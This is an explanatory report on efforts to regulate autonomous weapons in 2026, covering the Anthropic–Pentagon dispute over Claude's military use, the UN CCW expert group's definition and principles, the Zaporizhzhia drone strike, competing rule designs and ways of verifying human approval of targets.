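In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract that the Pentagon's policy did not contain. The Pentagon used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on its classified networks, including for operations against Iran. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company said humans should make the final decision to use force.

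Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The designation is meant to protect the government from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* in Broadband Breakfast (2026).

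The Pentagon has prevailed so far. C4ISRNET reported around 1 October 2026 that a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting. Trump's June memorandum also made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. Other suppliers now have a strong incentive to accept the terms that Anthropic refused.

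Both sides had reasonable arguments. A commander cannot plan a mission around software that its maker might withdraw halfway through, and voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. But the people who train a model may know better than its buyer how it fails, and people normally expect a manufacturer to say if its product is unsafe for a particular use. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Congress should help set the limits, so that they do not depend on a company or on the executive branch's reading of the law.

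The restriction on weapons might have changed little at first. If the Pentagon's June statement was accurate, its AI was not selecting or striking targets by itself, so the argument was about what the AI might do later. The restriction would also have applied only to Anthropic's models, and the drones in Ukraine use small vision programs that run on cheap computers and that manufacturers can get without Anthropic's permission. But large models can help select targets before a drone takes off, and the contract could have prevented the military from handing that whole process to Claude. The restriction would also have been an outright ban, which neither the declaration nor Directive 3000.09 contains for autonomous weapons.

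### The texts and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Suppose a state that had endorsed the declaration launched the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and that the Ukrainian account of its software is correct. Investigators could ask which senior officials oversaw the drone's development, whether the operators checked what stood around the petrol station and understood the software's weaknesses, and whether anyone tested the drone among apartment buildings. If nobody had tested it there, the state would probably have broken its promise under paragraph I. Under paragraph J, it would also have to explain why the drone had no antenna, which meant nobody could stop it as it flew towards the building, but it might point to an automatic safeguard that had failed. It would not have to show that a person had approved the propane tanks as a target, so a state with good answers to all these questions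 could have launched the same drone. Under Directive 3000.09, an American unit would also have needed a drone that had passed both senior reviews or received a waiver, because no exemption covers an unsupervised attack on a petrol station. Its lawyers might argue that the drone was semi-autonomous and needed no reviews because the operators had selected the station, but the code for recognising propane tanks would again weaken that argument.

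## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed?

The UN talks in Geneva have agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a set of principles for their use, but not on any new binding rule. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted both by consensus in September 2026. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the group until 2028 to turn them into an "instrument", which could be anything from a treaty to a declaration. When the Dutch hosts of the Hague summit left autonomous weapons to other meetings, they mainly had these talks in mind.

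### From 2014 to 2026

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. They set up the GGE in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019. The principles don't require any government to give up a weapon, but they state that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

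Two years later the group failed to agree on a report on possible rules for the convention's 2021 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The parties kept the group going, and in 2023 they gave it the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, governments that wanted one and governments that opposed one could work on the same text.

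Any of the 128 parties to the CCW can block a decision. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and supporters of new rules have won large majorities there. Fox News reports that more than 160 countries backed a 2023 resolution calling on governments to address the risks of autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which is a stronger request than the 2023 one. But the Assembly cannot order the CCW's parties to negotiate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted them to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

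Support also grew among the CCW's parties. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the GGE's draft was ready to be a basis for negotiations. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, welcomed the declaration in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, but thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 70 of them were parties to the convention. That is about 55% of the parties, enough to win a vote but not to produce a consensus.

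### The last night of the drafting

The GGE met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. By March 2026, Belgium's delegate had warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegations deleted every paragraph that somebody disliked, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

Many deletions came in the last week. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. On the final evening the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so. He therefore dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of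 Saturday.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The GGE on LAWS published a full draft in December 2025, which shows in detail what governments were negotiating. But several of its clauses were gone by September, as the Chair, delegates and campaigners made clear at the time.

### Why the word "identify" matters

The definition depends on what a system can do. The group considered proposals to define these weapons by their design purpose or primary function instead, but did not adopt them, according to a United Nations transcript of the last evening. An army therefore cannot exempt a drone from the definition by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft.

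The Pentagon and the ICRC define autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" targets. The GGE's definition adds "identify" and covers only weapons capable of all three. The addition could exclude some weapons, even though the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection as the core of the definition.

Suppose analysts watching surveillance video mark ten vehicles as enemy trucks and send the positions to a cheap strike drone. The drone can steer to a position and pick whichever truck is nearest, but it cannot tell a truck from a haystack. It selects and engages by itself, so the shorter definition could cover it. Under the longer one, its owner could argue that people did the identifying. (The GGE's exclusion for a "specific group of targets" chosen by people would probably let this drone out anyway.)

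A weapon that attacks everything is a more worrying case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker, described drones that destroyed whatever they found in an area near Bakhmut. A government could claim that such a drone falls outside the definition because it strikes anything warm that moves, and so identifies nothing. But the drone has to distinguish a warm moving thing from the ground behind it, which seems to be a kind of identification. Governments would have to settle this in a treaty rather than leave it to lawyers after an attack.

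The word "identify" may change little for the United States, because the Pentagon already defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. The December draft also covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so two drones could count as one system if one identifies trucks and the other strikes them with no person intervening in between.

### What the text prohibits

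Diplomats call the GGE's approach "two-tier", meaning that it prohibits some autonomous weapons and sets conditions for the rest. The December draft contained three prohibitions on use:

- Armies may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with IHL.
- They may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use".
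- They may not use one to attack civilians or civilian objects.

The first and third mostly repeat existing law. The second is more specific, because it applies to the officer's knowledge at the moment of launch. An officer who sends a drone to hunt trucks in a valley without knowing what else there might match its target profile would have trouble showing that she could anticipate the effects. But the words "as required by IHL" refer back to existing law, which governments disagree about.

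In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) on the July draft, the ICRC asked governments to keep this prohibition, along with a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, a drone is predictable if its operators know what it will do, and reliable if it does so every time. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what happened, and explainable if people can understand why.

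According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version contains none of these four qualities. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter on the talks, reports complaints early in 2026 that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft. The language was back by July. Some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, so on 3 September the Chair tried to keep them in the text by explaining them more fully.

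The Chair's summary of the final report mentions a softer requirement, that people "can" understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. He said he chose this wording because understanding is difficult to ensure. This small change could matter because a drone with a thorough manual can be understood even if the officer who launches it hasn't read the manual.

The final text also no longer mentions design and development, so it places less responsibility on the engineers who design a drone's target recognition. Human Rights Watch adds that the text now refers only to IHL instead of all international law, which leaves out the human rights rules that would restrict police use.

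### Keeping prohibited weapons for training

Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could still keep, acquire or transfer the "minimum quantity necessary" of such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, provided they destroyed the weapons once they no longer needed them.

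The exception was sensible because air-defence crews learn more about stopping drones like the Russian V2U from a real one than from a drawing, and engineers need something to test their interceptors against. But "minimum quantity" did not specify a number, and an army training crews in twenty cities might in good faith want hundreds. Such a limit is even harder to apply to software, because an army that keeps one working copy of a prohibited targeting program can install it on any number of ordinary drones.

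On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph that had gone "through numerous variations", according to a United Nations transcript. This seems to have been the paragraph on ownership, since Austria's delegate regretted losing the language on manufacturing it contained. The Chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph could return in later negotiations.

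The loophole was closed only because the rule containing it was deleted. States agreed on limits to the use of these weapons, but not on what they may build, store or sell. Armenia's delegate regretted that the revised text did not address transfers or the risk that a weapon sold to one buyer might end up with another.

### Drones that hunt people

The text does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, which is the ban campaigners most want. In August, the ICRC proposed forbidding states to develop or use any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. This would have covered a drone searching for armed men as well as one searching for anyone.

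Article 36 said in 2025 that governments were unlikely to resolve this point soon. The group did not resolve it in 2026 either, so the weapons most like those in *Slaughterbots* are still subject only to the general conditions that also apply to a drone that targets tanks.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to make sure the use and effects of autonomous weapons complied with the law. The phrase was a compromise between "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the Pentagon's standard, it let each government decide what was appropriate.

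By the last week the wording had become "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control", so "control" could also mean a program that keeps a drone inside its search area. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

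People do not have to exercise judgment and control during the attack. Italy's delegate said afterwards that the text recognised judgment and control "exercised directly or indirectly". An officer who sets a target profile and a search area before launch could claim to control the drone indirectly for the next two hours. Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

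The text could not require a person to approve each target, because a weapon that needed approval would fall outside the definition. The GGE was writing conditions for weapons that work without that approval, so anyone who wants a human in the loop for every strike would need a different rule. The conditions are still useful, because even a loose requirement gives critics a standard to hold an army to. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates in the final week to keep the paragraph on the human role.

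### Limits on targets, time and area

In December the draft listed five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. They were to:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- keep the effects foreseeable and controllable, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
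- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that they could deactivate it in time, "and/or" give it a way to destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The second measure is the most relevant to mistaken attacks, because where a drone searches heavily affects what share of its attacks are mistaken. But the draft contained no figures, so an officer would have set all four limits whether they allowed a drone to search 50 km of road for two hours and strike up to four trucks, or to search an empty field for ten minutes.

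The fifth measure would have been a firmer restriction. The ICRC understands it as limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. Such a rule would have barred autonomous drones from attacking ordinary trucks and vans even when an army was using them, and these vehicles are a large part of what Ukraine's Hornets attack. The group had removed the measure by July, and the ICRC asked unsuccessfully for its return.

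The measure limiting a system's power to change its mission parameters was probably removed in the final hours. Turkey was still interpreting a clause about mission parameters on the last evening, but a week later France's delegate listed such limits among the missing elements. Human Rights Watch says the reference to ethics was also removed.

It is less certain what happened to the limits on duration and area. Italy's delegate said the final text contained measures that "concretely translate" the ideas of judgment and control. Panama's delegate regretted that the text had lost some of the guidance on applying those ideas. They could both be right if the group shortened the list of measures.

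### Where governments stood

In September, a week after the GGE finished, delegates met to prepare the November conference and explained what they wanted from it. Their statements, which are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, show national positions more reliably than the labels "for" and "against" a treaty. Turkey had already given its view, on the last evening of the GGE.

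| State | What its delegate wanted in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate, but only within the CCW |
| Panama | Negotiations on a protocol; if the old mandate continued, at most five days of meetings |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but ready to accept whatever could win consensus |
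| Italy | An "agreed approach" towards governing these weapons |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support |
| Japan | Further discussion, leading to rules that everyone could accept |
| South Korea | Further work in the GGE, with all the major states |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone, and continued development of rules |
| India | More time for the GGE to deliberate and exchange national practices |
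| United States | Several years of more frequent meetings on how existing law applies |
| Russia | A GGE that remained a forum for discussion, and no additional restrictions |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding treaty |

European states were divided. Austria and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument. France was willing to accept an outcome without a negotiating mandate, although it had joined the 42 states that called the draft ready in 2025. The United Kingdom had not joined that group, and in September 2026 its delegate praised the GGE's work at length but did not ask for a treaty.

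China's delegate hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce a mandate for the next stage. Those negotiations would be about the mandate itself, so the statement neither supported nor opposed negotiating a treaty. China may have wanted to keep both options open.

Russia was the most direct. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide its own forms and methods of human control. The American delegate was more positive about the GGE's text and discussed what the group would need "to develop an instrument", including subgroups for legal and technical questions. But the delegate mainly wanted the group to clarify existing law, which can take many years.

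### The November conference

The CCW holds a review conference only every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on Associated Press reporting.

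They did not get it. A majority of countries supported a binding agreement and the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The president of the conference, a Swiss ambassador, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed on "elaborate" instead. (Yeni Şafak has "develop", which may be a translation of the French *élaborer*.)

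The new verb, "elaborate", leaves open what the experts will produce. Governments normally negotiate commitments they expect to keep, whereas experts could elaborate a handbook, though the mandate doesn't prevent them from elaborating a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the GGE has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

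This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, because the group now has to write the instrument itself rather than just elements of one. It also goes further than Russia wanted in September, because the group must produce a text as well as hold discussions. The two-year timetable is closer to what the United States had requested than to the single year campaigners wanted. If the GGE keeps meeting for ten days a year, it will have 20 days to work on the legal questions left unsettled after its previous 30 days of meetings.

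The decision on whether to make the instrument binding has moved to 2028, and the same states will be able to block it. A government that doesn't want binding rules can help write the instrument, weaken it as much as possible, and then refuse to make it binding. For governments that want a treaty, every concession to keep Russia and the United States in the talks makes the text less worth turning into law.

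Supporters had considered ways around a veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised them in August that they could use a procedural route if consensus failed. Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had raised as an option in a joint paper. This article lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy parties are a majority, so there may already have been enough supporters, but the new conference could also stall if it kept the practice of deciding by consensus. Nobody seems to have tried to use Article 8 in November.

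Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that it fell short of what Guterres had sought. She told reporters that governments could still agree on a binding treaty. She was also disappointed that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how well governments were implementing the convention's existing rules. Anews does not say which governments were responsible for those disagreements.

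The ICRC regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and said they had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticized the agreement for not establishing the steps needed to adopt new rules.

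Nakamitsu and the campaigners mostly agree on the facts but differ over what to compare them with. An agreed definition and a mandate to write an instrument are real progress compared with the group's failure in 2021. But the talks have progressed more slowly than the drones. In 2021, the best-known report of an autonomous attack was a few disputed lines about Libya. By the time the group makes its recommendation in 2028, the Zaporizhzhia strike will be more than two years old, and governments would still have to ratify any treaty.

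### The GGE text and the Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia two months before the GGE adopted its text. Russia had endorsed none of the REAIM statements, but it joined the consensus on the GGE's text. If the Ukrainian account of the software is right, the drone probably meets the text's definition, but nothing in the text would have required a person to approve the propane tanks as a target. Russia could say that its operators exercised control indirectly when they chose the petrol station and loaded the types of object to attack, and that one site and a few types of object are limits on area and target. The missing antenna might not have violated the December draft either, because the draft allowed a self-destruct mechanism in place of an off switch. Russia would have found it much harder to argue that the attack met the restriction to military objects, since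 a petrol station is civilian unless it contributes to military action, but the group had dropped that restriction by July. The text still prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Investigators could ask what the operators knew about the apartment building on the drone's route, and whether they had any good reason to think the drone would clear it. If they had none, the launch was probably prohibited under the GGE's text, but only because the law that binds Russia already prohibited it.

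## What would a rule have to say, and could anyone check it?

A rule on autonomous drones would have to specify which targets, if any, a machine may select by itself, and what a person must know or do before it attacks. The three main options are a ban on any attack without human approval of the target, the Red Cross proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, and a duty to exercise human judgement with no ban. All three would be hard to check, because a software change can let a drone that used to wait for a person's approval attack without it.

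### A ban on attacks without human approval

The strictest rule would prohibit a weapon from attacking until a person has approved the specific target. This would ban the drone that hunts trucks on a supply road, the quadcopters that Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut and, if the Ukrainian account is right, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Having an operator who could only veto an attack would not satisfy the rule. Drones with terminal guidance would remain legal as long as a pilot had marked the target.

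The same ban would prohibit many missile defences. Suppose a ship's radar picks up ten missiles 6 km away, each flying at 300 metres per second. The crew has 20 seconds to respond, or two seconds per missile. Tanks carry similar defences against rockets, and a rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. The ICRC counts both kinds of defence as autonomous weapons, and even the Future of Life Institute says automated missile defence does not raise the concerns it campaigns on.

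The ban would therefore need an exception. An exception for shooting down missiles and drones would be safer than one for "defensive" weapons, since an army can call almost any weapon defensive. It would still carry some risk. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide and approved the launch. A British military inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

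### When approval is only a formality

The easiest way to evade an approval rule is to have an operator approve hundreds of targets after only a glance at each. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace, one officer working eight hours a day could review all 37,000 names in about 26 days.

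The officers were anonymous. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes. But if the officers' account is accurate, a rule requiring human approval would have changed very little, since a person already approved every name. Palayer and Bruun (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine helped widen the diplomatic debate from autonomous weapons to software that supports targeting.

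A useful approval rule would therefore have to define approval. France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, offers a sensible starting point. It says that an operator or commander must be able to check a system's results and set them aside if necessary. Requiring a minimum review time per target would help less, because an operator can look at a screen for 30 seconds without assessing the target.

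A better test would check whether operators ever reject a target. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting fake images of weapons among the real suitcases. An army could insert images of civilian trucks among the suggested targets, with no weapon set to fire if the operator approved one. An operator who approved 95 out of 100 of them would be a very weak safeguard against mistaken strikes.

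### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed rules that would allow only some attacks without human approval. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and armies could use them only where there are no civilians. The rules would also limit how long and how far these weapons search and how many attacks they make. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, though the ICRC's 2025 version accepts a self-destruct mechanism where this isn't feasible.

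The ICRC lists precedents in older treaties for most of these limits. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once the navy that laid them lost control of them, which is close to requiring a drone to disable itself when its radio link fails. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each is designed to detect and engage a single object, so there is a precedent for a numerical limit such as four attacks per drone. The 1997 landmine treaty bans mines designed to be set off by a person but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. A drone treaty could similarly ban attacks on people and still allow attacks on tanks.

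Under this proposal, the drones near Bakhmut would be illegal because they attacked people. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be illegal because a propane tank isn't military by nature and civilians lived next to the petrol station. A drone that spent ten minutes searching an evacuated valley for tanks could be legal, as could a supervised naval gun that shoots down missiles at sea.

But two parts of the proposal could prohibit useful defences. Interceptors that protect a city work above civilians, so a strict rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians would ban interceptors where people need them most. The ICRC also gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example of weapons likely to be unpredictable. A ban based on that example would cover an interceptor that uses a neural network to recognise incoming drones. A better rule would require testing how predictable a weapon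 is in practice, whatever software it uses.

They would also have to agree on what "unpredictable" means. Paul Scharre, who criticized the *Slaughterbots* film, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the proposal, the debate would shift to what that word means and what kinds of human-machine interaction are required, which is roughly what happened in Geneva.

A state could evade the ban on targeting people by describing the target as something else. A drone programmed to attack motorcycles or rifles would kill the people riding or holding them. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any drone that a person's presence can trigger, not only drones whose software lists "soldier" as a target.

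Armies would probably find the limit to objects that are military by nature the hardest to accept, because it would protect ordinary trucks even when they carry ammunition. In October 2025 the ICRC argued that this limit matched existing practice, but by March 2026 it was warning that the constraints on where and against what these weapons are used were loosening. Ukraine now uses thousands of Hornets against Russian supply vehicles. It is unclear how often an operator confirms the target, but Ukraine has much more to lose from this limit than it did in 2021.

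### A duty of human judgement with no ban

The most permissive kind of rule requires people to exercise judgement over the use of force but bans no weapon. The Pentagon's directive is of this kind, and the wording agreed in Geneva in September 2026 is close to it. Such a rule would not interfere with missile defences and could cover software that suggests targets to people.

The weakness of a duty to keep human control and judgement is that governments disagree about what it involves and whether it exists. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria and Pakistan argued in 2025 that the laws of war implicitly require human control and judgement. The United States answered that these are useful guidance but not a legal requirement. India and Israel questioned whether the wording would make it unclear which phases, from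 design to use, it covered.

People can exercise some control long before an attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two versions of human control in the Pentagon's directive. In the first, control by design, engineers build the weapon so that commanders can exercise judgement. In the second, which the article calls a "finger on the button", the weapon must finish its attacks within the time its users intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A timer could satisfy even this second version. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, also accepts control through design and programming, but wants people to keep control at every later stage too.

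A state could try to evade the duty by saying that its engineers exercised judgement when they wrote the target profile, and that its officer did so when she chose the road. A stricter version of the duty could list what the officer has to know, such as how often the drone mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, and a court could then ask whether she knew it.

The table compares the three designs, assuming that the army otherwise obeys the laws of war.

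| Weapon | Approval of every target | Red Cross proposal | Duty of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers into a tank its pilot has marked | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Drone that hunts tanks in an empty valley for ten minutes | Banned | Legal if predictable | Legal |
| Drone that hunts trucks on a supply road for two hours | Banned | Banned | Legal if the officer can justify it |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Banned | Banned | Legal if the officer can justify it |
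| Supervised ship's gun against missiles at sea | Banned without an exception | Legal | Legal |
| Autonomous interceptors above a city | Banned without an exception | Banned without an exception | Legal |

How broadly a treaty defines autonomous weapons affects all three designs. In *Box I* (2025), a statement to the Geneva experts, Stop Killer Robots asked for a broad definition so that governments could first agree on which weapons they were discussing and then ban only some of them. A narrow definition would leave some weapons outside both the bans and the limits.

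### The Paris declaration

France published the Paris declaration during an international AI summit in February 2025. Unlike the statement made in The Hague two years earlier, it deals directly with weapons and human control, but it defines the weapons it rules out narrowly. Its signatories promise not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating "totally outside" human control and a responsible chain of command, according to France's submission to the UN (in French). The promise is not legally binding.

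This probably covers very few of the drones that select their own targets. Nobody looked at the truck that the officer's drone destroyed, but she could still say that the drone was not totally outside human control, because she had planned its search.

French policy supports this reading. In 2024 France distinguished "fully" autonomous weapons, which operate completely outside human control, from "partially" autonomous ones, to which commanders can assign tasks within a specific framework. According to War on the Rocks, a French committee had earlier chosen an even narrower definition, under which a lethal autonomous weapon must be able to change "its own rules of operation". Few armies would want a weapon that could do this. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which reportedly looked for the types of object it had been trained to attack, would not meet that definition.

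Fewer states signed the declaration than signed the summit's main statement on AI, which had 60 signatories. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, counts 26 signatories to the declaration, most of them European, and France later counted 28. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* lists Italy, Greece, Portugal and Chile among them and reports that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. In Romansky's assessment, the summit's documents set out commitments but no concrete measures to carry them out.

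### Checking a setting in software

Inspectors can count missile silos because silos are large and hard to move. A rule requiring human approval is harder to check, because two drones with the same camera, computer and warhead may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's signal before attacking. Even if an inspector examined the software and found that it waits, the army could install a different version the next day.

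One answer is for the army to record every attack in a way that nobody can secretly change afterwards. Each record would include the image the operator saw, the software version, the target profile, and who approved the attack and when. A program would compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and include it in the next one, so altering an old record would change every later fingerprint. If the army sent the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, it would be caught if it rewrote the records, even though it could keep their contents secret. A drone that flies without a radio could not send back its final image, but its control station could still record what the officer ordered at launch.

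Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone strikes, and nobody approved the target in 1% of them. If inspectors check 50 strikes, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If they check 300, it is about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the records are complete and honest. An army could leave out its illegal flights, or have a clerk approve targets that nobody had looked at. The rule could deal with missing records by making an unrecorded attack a violation in itself. Investigators who found a drone's wreckage would then only have to show who launched it and that no record existed, which is easier than proving what an operator saw.

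The main drawback is the loss of military secrecy. An enemy could use the images to learn how far away a drone can recognise a tank, which decoys fool it, and where its crew was operating. A neutral team could read the records a year later, after the army had changed its software, but governments are unlikely to let even that team see everything.

Researchers have proposed using hardware for some of the checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign a certificate showing which model produced a result from which input, and says a limited version already exists. It also describes chips that block prohibited programs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar idea to drones, and suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense".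 It says this could be particularly valuable for preventing accidental escalation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that making chips tamper-proof faces major technical challenges, and drones add others. Guards can protect the chips in a data centre, but drones crash in enemy territory, where engineers can take their chips apart. An army that wanted to cheat could also replace the locked computer with an ordinary one. If the lock did prevent attacks without an operator's signal, heavy jamming would make the drone useless.

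### Can a norm work without inspectors?

A ban can change what armies do even if nobody inspects them. The ICRC says the most successful weapons bans were adopted before armies had used the weapon in battle, citing the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system. If a weapon is illegal, military lawyers can object to buying it, manufacturers find it harder to advertise, and allies may refuse to fight alongside an army that uses it.

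Autonomous drones are a harder case than blinding lasers, because they are already in use and they solve an urgent problem. Landmines are a better comparison, because armies had used them for decades and the number of victims still fell greatly after the 1997 treaty. The ICRC admits that mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before potential adversaries do.

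But violations of a rule against mines are also easier to detect. A mine that explodes under a farmer is evidence that somebody used a mine, while the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person approved the target. A norm would probably work best if violations left evidence, such as a missing antenna, the lack of a self-destruct mechanism, or a brochure offering a drone for use against people. This is an advantage of the Red Cross proposal over a rule requiring human approval of targets.

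Even under a ban on targeting people, the evidence found in a drone's software could be disputed. The standard version of YOLOv5, the program that the V2U reportedly runs, can recognise people as well as cars and dogs. Finding "person" in its list of objects would therefore not show that the army had set the drone to attack people. The label might even be there to help the drone avoid them. An inspector would need the settings that determine which objects trigger an attack.

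Reporting duties are dull, but they help a norm survive, and the Geneva talks showed how easily governments drop them. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the January draft's exception for keeping prohibited weapons came from the cluster munitions treaty. A participant noticed that the draft left out the reporting duties that accompany the exception in that treaty. If states had to declare how many prohibited drones they kept and why, other governments could at least compare the declarations with what turned up on the battlefield.

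### A treaty without the major powers

Governments that want a ban could negotiate one outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Bruun and colleagues mention two routes, through the UN General Assembly or outside the UN, as with the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. Human Rights Watch (2024) called a treaty outside the CCW the only realistic way to get strong legal standards. In November 2026 it was asking for a protocol within the CCW, but the outcome of that month's conference strengthens its earlier argument.

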